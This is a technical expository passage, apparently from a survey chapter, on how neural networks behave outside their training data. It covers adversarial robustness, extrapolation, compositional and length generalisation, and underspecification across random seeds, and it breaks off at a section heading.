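Suppose there are *k* training inputs with *d* features each, half of them labelled +1 and half −1, all of length √*d* and all perpendicular to one another. Let *P* be the sum of the positive inputs and *N* the sum of the negative ones. The two-layer ReLU network with the largest margin then needs only two hidden units:

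*f*(*x*) = max(0, *P* · *x*/*d*) − max(0, *N* · *x*/*d*)

The learned function gives every training input the correct score, exactly +1 or −1. Sharing one unit among all the inputs of a class takes smaller weights than giving each input its own.

Subtracting (*P* − *N*)/*k* from a positive training input moves it only slightly along each of the *k* training directions, but the effects add up. The first term falls from 1 to 1/2 and the second rises from 0 to 1/2, so the score drops to zero. The change has length √(*d*/*k*), and a slightly longer one in the same direction flips the class. The same change works on every positive training input, and its opposite works on every negative one.

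With 10,000 features and 1,000 training inputs, each input has length 100, and inputs from opposite classes are about 141 apart. A change of length 3.2 is enough to flip the class. But a change in a random direction, even one of length 50, flips the class less than once in a billion tries, so this network would look almost perfect in random testing.

A much more robust network exists for the same data. It has one hidden unit per training input, max(0, *xᵢ* · *x*/*d* − 1/2), and adds or subtracts each unit's output according to that input's label. Changing a training input by a length less than 50 can't switch off its own unit or switch on any other, so it can't flip the class. The difference in robustness isn't due to this network's bias terms, which the maximum-margin network lacks. If we allow biases in the maximum-margin network and count them in its norm, flipping a training input still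 takes a change of length √(*d*/*k*).

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks and nearly perpendicular training inputs. Every stationary point of the margin problem has the weakness, so the result holds even though we usually can't predict which one training will reach. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to inputs that form *k* clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. It proves that gradient flow leads to networks that classify new inputs from the clusters well, even with far more parameters than examples. Changes of length about √(*d*/*k*) still fool these networks, although other networks that fit the data can withstand changes of order √*d*.

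### Measured decision boundaries

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far it lies from 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs. For each photograph they searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify it, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which were also trained on adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy after changes of various lengths in the most harmful direction, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

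| Length of change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.40% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |

A photograph in this collection consists of 3,072 numbers. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over them, alters each by about 0.0045, or roughly one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. This result agrees with the theorems on how close the boundary is. The network is right on nearly all unaltered photographs, yet the boundary is still very near them.

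The number of dangerous directions does not fit the worked example. The example's boundary is flat near a training input, so no direction perpendicular to the nearest one crosses it. Paiton and colleagues found all 50 perpendicular directions for every photograph. A change of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 10.48%. The distance to the boundary mostly varied smoothly between these directions, which counts against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. The photographs and networks also do not meet the conditions of the theorems. CIFAR-10 has far more training images than features, so the images cannot all be nearly perpendicular, and the networks have many more than two layers.

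The comparison between networks supports the theory better. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter, while changing the architecture made much less difference. A network of the same design can therefore be considerably more robust than ordinary training makes it. In this case, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than four percentage points. The researchers also trained networks that read handwritten digits with five random seeds, and the distance from a given image to the boundary varied less between seeds than it did between images.

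All these distances are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller change that also works. Ruling one out would require formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a region.

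## What the learned function does outside the range of its data

Beyond its outermost training points, a network has no further examples to constrain its outputs. Its behavior there still depends on its training, and researchers can work it out for some networks. They first have to define "outside the range of the data," because three common definitions conflict.

An input can lie outside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). It can also lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the region where that distribution produces inputs, or be far from every training example. If the training inputs lie on a thin ring of radius 1, the centre of the ring is inside their hull but outside the support, at a distance of 1 from every example. A normal distribution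 has the whole space as its support, so an input a hundred standard deviations from the mean is inside the support but far from any example.

### Why the convex hull is a poor guide

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define extrapolation by the hull and show that this makes nearly every prediction an extrapolation. They cite a theorem about inputs drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new input from the same ball almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the number of training inputs exceeds about

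2^(*d*/2) / *d*

This is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions, and would be about 10⁴⁵⁹ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The numbers are so large because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 63% of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes that, under this definition, even generalising to new inputs from the training distribution requires extrapolation.

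Balestriero and colleagues checked this on real images. They took the 512 internal features of a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, picked a few at random, and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

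It doesn't help if the images vary in only a few ways. In a simulation with data on a single bent curve, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

Image classifiers are right about most ordinary test images even though these lie outside the hull, so being outside it is not a sign that a prediction will be poor. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution. This definition includes the centre of the ring but excludes ordinary test images.

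### Straight lines beyond the data

The output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer eventually becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. Each hidden unit adds at most one kink along the path, and the output is linear after the last kink.

Under that argument, the last kink could be very far away. Xu and colleagues proved that in very wide two-layer ReLU networks in lazy training, where the neural tangent kernel describes the result, the slope comes within any small ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε. They also trained networks of various depths and widths and found that the outputs became almost straight immediately outside the training range.

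Squaring a number shows what this costs. A network that fits *x*² closely on the interval from −3 to 3 leaves it with a slope of about 6, the slope of *x*² at 3, and continues as roughly 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 this gives 27, while the truth is 36. The gap is

*x*² − (6*x* − 9) = (*x* − 3)²

so it grows to 81 at *x* = 12. The minimum-norm interpolators of the previous section behave in the same way, because they extend the line through the last two training points. With points 0.1 apart, that line has a slope of 5.9 and reaches 26.7 at *x* = 6.

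Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units on this problem. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the outputs flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in transformers, the outputs continued in straight lines on both sides. At *x* = 200 the network returned about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but fitting *x*² normally takes units facing both ways, and 14 of 15 trained networks grew without limit in both directions.

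The linearity theorem describes inputs moving away from the origin, so it doesn't cover inputs near it. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers the case where all the training inputs are very far from the origin and the test input is close to it. In that case, the same kind of network extrapolates along a quadratic curve instead of a line.

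### When the straight line is right

If the true function is linear, a linear continuation can be correct, but only if the training inputs cover enough directions. For example, in a very wide ReLU network with one input and no bias terms, units that are active for positive inputs are inactive for negative ones, so the kernel value between 1 and −1 is zero. If the true function is *y* = *x* and the only training example is (1, 1), training never changes the output at −1, which averages 0 over random seeds instead of −1. Adding the example (−1, −1) makes the average output correct everywhere, because without bias terms it is a straight line through zero on each side.

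Xu and colleagues proved the general version for two-layer networks in lazy training. If the input has *d* coordinates, the network can recover a linear function everywhere from 2*d* examples, consisting of *d* perpendicular vectors and their negatives. With random examples, the network approaches the true linear function as the data grow, provided that the support of the training distribution includes a connected region reaching in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors became much larger when one coordinate stayed constant during training or when some coordinates took only one sign. They relate this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, the data lack the direction "camel without desert".

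A ReLU network can also extrapolate some functions with kinks. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |*x*|, which such a network learns and extrapolates with almost no error if the training interval includes the kink at zero. They separate two conditions. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must be sufficient to identify that function among those the network can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three, it won't reproduce the other forty-seven.

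### Confidence far from the data

A classifier's confidence grows as its outputs grow. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total. If one score has a slope of 2 along some direction and the only other score has a slope of 1, the gap between them grows by 1 per unit of distance. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

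Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these classifiers become highly confident in almost every direction as the input moves far from the data. The theorem covers classifiers made of ReLU and ordinary linear, convolutional or pooling layers, provided that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes far out. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't prevent this. If the scores are divided by 10, the input just has to go ten times as far to reach the same confidence.

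Some classifiers become unsure far from their training data. A radial basis function network adds up bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from the examples these functions all fade to zero, so with ten classes the network gives each class a probability near 10%. For image networks, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them, including on the small change to each noise image that raised confidence most. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, and test error on the original task stayed similar.

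The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the data.

### One normalisation layer keeps the output bounded

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so a very large input has little more effect than a moderate one in the same direction.

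Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, worked out the consequence for infinitely wide networks in lazy training. With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the kernel value of an input with itself, *K*(*x*, *x*), never exceeds some constant *C*. The kernel between two different inputs cannot exceed *C* either, since

|*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)| ≤ √(*K*(*x*, *x*) × *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ))

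The trained output, averaged over random starts, is a sum of *n* such kernel values with fixed coefficients, so a single finite bound holds for all inputs. In the earlier example with two training inputs, the coefficients for the average prediction were 3 and −2. If *C* were 2, the average output could not exceed (3 + 2) × 2 = 10 in size for any input. Ziomek and colleagues proved that for networks of this kind without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without bound.

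The bound depends on training as well as architecture. The parameter settings with the lowest training loss can provably include ones that give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation. Knowing only the architecture and the training loss is therefore not enough to rule those settings out.

In experiments, ordinary networks with two hidden layers levelled off outside the training range if they had layer normalisation, and continued the local trend if they didn't. This happened whether the data followed a sine, a parabola or a straight line, though levelling off is wrong for a straight line. In a real task, the researchers trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. On the larger proteins, *R*² was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than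 predicting the mean). On small proteins the scores were almost equal, at about 0.60 and 0.58, so a test on those alone would hardly have shown the difference.

A bounded output can still be a confident one, because a score gap of 10 is enough for near certainty.

### Drift towards a constant

Networks with high-dimensional inputs often make less confident predictions on unfamiliar data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared networks' outputs with the best constant answer, the single output that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. This is the mean label under squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier.

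Researchers trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets of images and text, then tested them on shifted data, such as noisy photographs or sketches of the same objects. To measure the shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the networks' outputs tended to be to the best constant, meaning the single output that would minimize the average training loss if it were given for every input. Some of the networks predicted a variance as well as a mean, and their predicted variance rose with the shift, which counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink.

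Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. The weight matrices there respond mainly to a few directions, and unfamiliar inputs have smaller components along those directions than training inputs do. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore weakens from layer to layer until the bias terms determine most of the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and they do not claim to know when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

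### Why the results do not conflict

These findings concern different networks and different ways of leaving the data.

| Result | Network | Test inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Very wide two-layer ReLU, no normalisation | Moving away without limit | Becomes linear |
| Hein and colleagues | ReLU classifier | Moving away without limit | Confidence approaches 100% |
| Ziomek and colleagues | Infinitely wide, with layer normalisation | Any size | Average stays within a finite limit |
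| Kang and colleagues | Ordinary image and text networks | Unfamiliar content, ordinary size | Tends towards the best constant |

A sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but its pixel values are no larger. Kang and colleagues' theory also limits the length of every input to 1, whereas the theorems on linear growth and confidence apply only when inputs can be arbitrarily long.

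The same function can stay near a constant on one unfamiliar input and move far from it on another. Suppose the output is 5 + *w* · *x*, and an unfamiliar image has *w* · *x* = 0.01 because it barely matches the pattern in *w*. The output is then 5.01, close to the constant 5. Multiplying every pixel by 1,000 raises the output to 15. An engineer forecasting the output therefore needs to know how the input will differ from the training data.

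### Input features that supply the missing structure

Engineers can improve extrapolation by changing the inputs so that the network only has to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues did this for bodies moving under gravity. When the inputs were masses, positions and velocities, their networks extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. The networks extrapolated better when they were also given, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one multiplied by the vector to it from the other and divided by the cube of the distance between them. This input adds no information, but it leaves only sums and multiples to learn.

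The architecture can also help a network extrapolate. The shortest distance to a town is the minimum, over all neighbouring towns, of the shortest distance to that neighbour plus the length of the road from there. If the architecture computes this minimum, the learned part only has to add. Xu and colleagues found that such networks worked on larger and differently shaped maps.

Periodic features helped the earlier sine network in a different way. The pair (sin *x*, cos *x*) always lies on the same circle, so even when *x* is outside the training interval, its features fall within the range covered in training. Aguilar and colleagues found that periodic features also help without retraining. When TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, extrapolated the sine, its error was 226.2% with *x* as input and 0.1% with the periodic features. But if the true function had been the Taylor polynomial,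 the predictions made from the periodic features would have had an error of 99.8%.

Taking logarithms doesn't bring new inputs back into the range of the data, so the learner must still extrapolate correctly. In another test, Aguilar and colleagues used noisy values of *x*² between 1 and 2 and asked for predictions up to 10. The relation becomes a straight line after taking logarithms of both *x* and *y*, and fitting a line gave an error of 3.2%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3% because it did not continue the line.

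It was also hard to tell from the data which features were right. The function 4^(*x* − 1) equals *x*² at 1 and 2 and stays close to it in between, but at 10 it is 262,144, while *x*² is 100. A line fitted on the assumption of exponential growth had an error of more than 9,999%.

A little data from just outside the range can settle such a choice. The sine and its Taylor polynomial differ by about 0.095 at *x* = 4. Twelve examples there are enough to tell them apart, compared with at least 51,000 between −π and π, according to the formula that Aguilar and colleagues prove for this situation.

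### Guarding against a predictable error

Predicting a network's behavior is useful even when the network will be wrong. Suppose an engineer knows that a network continues in a straight line beyond *x* = 3, matching the true function's value and slope at that point, and that the true function's second derivative never exceeds *M* in size. The error at *x* is then at most *M*(*x* − 3)²/2. If the true function is *x*², *M* is 2, so the error is at most 1 up to *x* = 4, and the engineer can switch to another system beyond that point.

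A drift towards a constant is harder to notice, and Rocha and colleagues consider it more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middle value arouses less suspicion than a huge one. Kang and colleagues instead arranged for the constant to be a safe answer. Their system earned 1 point for naming the right class of a CIFAR-10 image, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

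0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so a network that drifts to the averages will abstain. It abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because none of its training labels was "abstain", and its rewards fell further behind as the shift increased, although the two had done about equally well on familiar images. The safeguard is only as reliable as the drift itself, so it may fail on adversarial inputs, where the drift did not always occur.

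## New combinations of familiar features and longer inputs

A situation can be new to a network even when every part of it is familiar. For example, a driving system may have trained on snow and on roadworks, but never on roadworks in snow. Each measurement stays within its training range, so the results on distant inputs do not apply. The network's behavior depends instead on how it combines what it learned about each part.

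### Withholding part of the input space

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study this problem with inputs made of *d* bits, each +1 or −1. They withhold some combinations of bits, train the network on all the other inputs until it fits them, and test it on the withheld ones. They call this test "generalisation on the unseen".

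Suppose the label is *x*₁ × *x*₂ and every training input has *x*₁ = 1. Then *x*₁*x*₂ equals *x*₂ throughout training, so both functions fit perfectly, and so does any mixture

(1 − *a*) *x*₂ + *a* *x*₁*x*₂

On the withheld inputs, *x*₁ is −1 and the right answer is −*x*₂. A network that has learned to output *x*₂ is therefore wrong on all of them.

Any function of such bits can be written as a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Among the functions that fit the training data exactly, the minimum-degree interpolator has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the longest products, with ties broken by the next longest, and so on. It is always unique, and in the example it is *x*₂.

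It is not always wrong on every withheld input. Take the majority vote of three voters, which equals (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)/2, and suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃)/2

When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, this gives 1 if the third votes +1 and −3 if the third votes −1. The majority is −1 either way, so the sign is right only when the third votes −1.

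The bias is easiest to explain in a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. A typical random feature contains each product of *k* bits with a squared coefficient of about 1/*d*ᵏ, so the model needs large output weights to express long products. Ignoring constant factors, the squared output weights for the mixture above sum to (1 − *a*)² × *d* + *a*² × *d*². This sum is smallest at *a* = 1/(*d* + 1), which is about 6% for 15 bits and 0.1% for a thousand. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum, so it learns almost exactly *x*₂.

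Abbe and colleagues have proofs for only some of the models in which they found the bias:

| Model | Evidence | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Proof | Label depends on a few of very many bits; very many features; weaker for ReLU |
| Diagonal linear network, two or more layers | Proof | Linear target, one bit fixed in training, tiny starting weights |
| Fully connected linear network, two layers | Proof | As above, and the second layer must start larger than the first |
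| Deeper fully connected linear network | Conjecture and experiments | |
| Transformer in which every position attends to all others | Experiments | Can fade when nearly every bit affects the label |
| ReLU-type network with four hidden layers, and very wide two-layer network in rich training | Experiments | Learns a mixture that includes some of the longer products |

Language models usually have causal attention, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A transformer with causal attention and no information about position learned *a* = 0.55 when the label was the product of the first two bits and the first bit was fixed, but *a* was about zero when the second was fixed instead. So the forecast can depend on the positions of the relevant bits. It also depends on the kind of input, since *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) found that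 the bias is often weaker when the inputs are not bits.

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these tests. They trained ordinary transformers on the product of two bits, withholding one of the four combinations. For all five random seeds, the transformers got every seen input right and every withheld input wrong. On a three-bit majority task, the transformers averaged 60% accuracy on the withheld inputs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between seeds. If every run had learned the minimum-degree interpolator, their results would have agreed much more closely.

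Ma and colleagues also corrected the failure by adding a trainable mask to the attention scores. The mask initially favoured attention between the bits that belong together, and accuracy on the withheld inputs rose to 100% on both tasks. Building the same pattern into the starting weights of the attention layers instead left the two-bit result at 0%, because training erased the pattern. An engineer must know which bits interact to design such a mask.

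### Adding up what each component contributed

For very wide networks in lazy training, the fixed kernel allows more detailed predictions. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) apply this kernel to inputs made of separate components, such as a colour and a shape. They assume that the kernel value of two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

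Suppose there are two components, and the kernel value is *k*₀ for inputs that share neither and *k*₁ for inputs that share one. A new combination shares at most one component with any training example. If the function starts at zero, the prediction is a sum of kernel values with fixed coefficients, which here becomes

*k*₀ × *C* + (*k*₁ − *k*₀) × (*C*_colour + *C*_shape)

*C* is the sum of all the coefficients, *C*_colour is the sum over training examples with the same colour as the new input, and *C*_shape is the sum over examples with the same shape. The model therefore adds a value for the colour to a value for the shape, whatever the true rule is. With three or more components, it also adds a value for each partial combination that appeared in training.

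This rules out some tasks. Suppose a model must judge whether two items belong to the same group, with A and C in one group and D and F in another, and that none of the pairs below appeared in training. Let *u* be the value of the first item and *v* the value of the second. For matching pairs to score positive, *u*(A) + *v*(C) and *u*(D) + *v*(F) must be positive. For the other pairs to score negative, *u*(A) + *v*(F) and *u*(D) + *v*(C) must be negative. But the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, so no such values exist. The model therefore cannot infer that A matches C from having learned that A matches B and B matches C. It can handle an ordering, because the difference between two items' ranks is additive.

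### Two ways to fail on a solvable task

Even when an additive rule would be right, the minimum-norm solution may not be additive. Suppose the two components stand for numbers, the label is their sum, and training contains only pairs with at least one 0. To output 3 for the pair (3, 0), the model can use a value for the component 3 or for this exact pair. The minimum-norm solution uses both, in proportion to how strongly the kernel represents them. If *S* is the share for each single component, the share for the exact pair is 1 − 2*S*. With *S* = 0.4, the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so the output of 3 is split into 2 for the component and 1 for the pair.

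At the new pair (3, 4), only the component values apply, and the model predicts two-thirds of 7, or about 4.7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. If *p* of the numbers appear in training with every partner, and the numbers average zero both among these and overall, the prediction for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

*pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

With *p* = 4 the factor rises to 0.89. It is the same whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of those *p* numbers.

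The other failure is a shortcut. Suppose that two features each point to category 1 or 2, and a context determines which feature counts. Training leaves out every input whose first feature points to 2 and whose second points to 1:

| First feature, second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1 (withheld) | 2 | 1 |

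Answering with the number of the context is right in four of the six training cases and wrong in both withheld ones. Some kernel models learned this shortcut, memorised the exceptions and got every withheld input wrong, while others got every one right. The difference came from the network's depth and nonlinear operation, which determine how strongly the kernel represents each partial combination.

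Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on pairs and triples of images, using convolutional networks for handwritten digits, and ResNets and vision transformers for CIFAR-10. An additive model predicted the networks' responses to new combinations well. On the addition task, the outputs were roughly the true sums multiplied by a factor below 1. This factor grew with the size of the training set, as the formula implies. It also grew when the images were farther apart, which made the convolutional networks represent them more separately. On the context task, all the architectures did worse than chance in the version described above, but better than chance when training left out fewer combinations.

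These are good forecasts of the kind of error, but not of its exact size. In one case, the range of the numbers mattered, contrary to the theory. Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested deep networks only on tasks with an additive solution, so their experiments do not show whether these networks, like the kernel, are unable to match A with C.

### Longer inputs

A longer input can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Length generalisation means performing a task correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Abbe and colleagues use the minimum-degree bias to explain why length generalisation fails for parity, the product of all the bits. They keep the number of bits fixed and treat the number of −1s as the length. If training on three bits includes at most one −1, the minimum-degree interpolator is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2. For inputs with two −1s, it gives −3, but the parity is +1.

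*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores every position that never varied in training. If the extra positions of a long input were constant during training, this bias would prevent generalization to longer inputs on every task that depends on those positions, not only parity. However, transformers do generalize to longer inputs on some tasks.

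*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the prediction that transformers learn the minimum-degree interpolator. The label is 1 if all of 20 bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In training, the last five bits were always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator would therefore miss any 0 among them, but a trained transformer detected these 0s with 100% accuracy. Checking every position for a 0 is simpler for attention than checking only the first fifteen.

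Abbe and colleagues consider this a boundary case because every bit affects the label. In their own experiments, a transformer almost learned the true product of four bits when the input had no other bits, but moved to the minimum-degree interpolator after they added a few irrelevant ones. This result supports their reading, although the task is different.

Zhou and colleagues propose a measure of simplicity for transformers, based on the length of programs in a language called RASP-L. It is their restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate what transformer layers do. Each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one layer. The language has no loops, and a program may compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but not do other arithmetic with them. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program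 solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training inputs.

| Task | Short program found | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
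| Copy symbols that never repeat | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | No | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance five symbols beyond training |
| Parity | No | No better than chance five symbols beyond training |

Copying a string shows why the programs matter. If no symbol repeats, the network can find its last output symbol in the original string and output the one after it. If symbols repeat, it must keep track of exactly how far it has copied, which requires arithmetic on positions.

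Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to change how well networks handled longer inputs. For parity, they labelled the positions and had the network write down the running parity after each 1, so each step needed only a short program. After training on inputs up to length 40, every run was perfect at length 50. For finding the most frequent symbol, writing out intermediate steps made the task harder to program, and performance fell. These interventions are stronger evidence for the conjecture than the original seven tasks, which earlier researchers had partly explored.

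A task that a short program can solve may still be hard for a transformer to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically, so a short program may not be easy to find.

### A theorem for an idealised learner

The conjecture left open how to prove that no suitable program exists. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed this with C-RASP, a precisely defined language. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, a program can check whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s by counting each letter and comparing the two counts.

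They proved a guarantee for an idealised learner that is given every input up to length *n*/2 and selects a transformer that fits them all while keeping a penalty nearly as small as possible. The penalty covers the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough *n* the selected transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*. The penalty stays bounded as *n* grows, so the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm fails at some input length, so none of them fits the training data once it includes long enough inputs.

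Ordinary training has no such penalty and sees only a sample of the inputs, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Huang and colleagues therefore tested ordinarily trained transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. They trained the transformers on lengths up to 50, chose the training settings by performance at lengths up to 100, and measured success at lengths 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four.

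One of the failed tasks looks very easy. The network must recognise strings of *a*, *b* and *e* in which the last symbol other than *e* is *b*. A machine only has to remember one symbol to do this, but whether *a* or *b* came last cannot be determined from symbol counts.

Newer experiments match the forecast. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on regular languages with strings up to length 200 and tested them on strings up to length 500. Across random seeds, accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and fell steadily with length for the others. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account known, but tries to fix some of its problems.

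### How long the training inputs must be

The main problem is that the theorem guarantees success only above some unspecified training length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) derived bounds for certain simple programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no computable bound exists for the general case, even for two-layer programs of known size.

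Their proof uses equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If it has one, the program accepts some strings, but perhaps only enormously long ones. If we could compute a bound on the length at which this program first differs from one that rejects everything, a computer could decide whether a solution exists by checking every string up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, so no such bound can be computed in general.

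Real transformers calculate with fixed precision, and for these Yang and colleagues do find a bound on how long the training strings need to be. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long. These are worst cases for perfect learning, so they are compatible with the quick success on counting and sorting. But engineers generally cannot use the theory to determine whether training up to length 50 is enough for a particular task.

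### What each forecast requires

A forecaster needs only the training data and a description of each input as a list of bits to calculate the minimum-degree interpolator. This does not require knowing the true rule, so the method can predict a network's wrong answer on a withheld input before anyone knows the right one. However, few real inputs come as lists of bits, and the forecaster must also know that the network is of a kind that has the bias.

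To use the kernel theory, a forecaster likewise does not need the labels outside the training set, but does need to know the components of each input and how strongly the network represents single components and combinations of them. The forecaster can calculate these strengths from the architecture of a wide network with random features, but they may change during training in a network that learns its own features.

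To forecast length generalisation with C-RASP, a forecaster must already know the true rule, then check whether a C-RASP program for it exists. If none exists, the forecaster expects errors on long inputs but does not learn what the network will output. In principle, running the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data would give those outputs, but Zhou and colleagues think that finding this program is probably intractable. The forecast is therefore most useful for tasks such as sorting and arithmetic, where engineers can already write down the correct answer for every input.

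## When networks with the same test score behave differently

The fifth premise is that the selection is stable, meaning that retraining with another random seed gives a network that behaves in much the same way. The majority-vote transformers of the previous section cast doubt on this, because their accuracy on withheld inputs varied widely between seeds. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere. Such a procedure still has an implicit bias, but the bias only partly determines which model it returns, and the rest depends on incidental details such as the random seed.

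*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, documents this problem in image recognition, medicine and language processing. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation between copies of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

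### Counting brackets or nesting them

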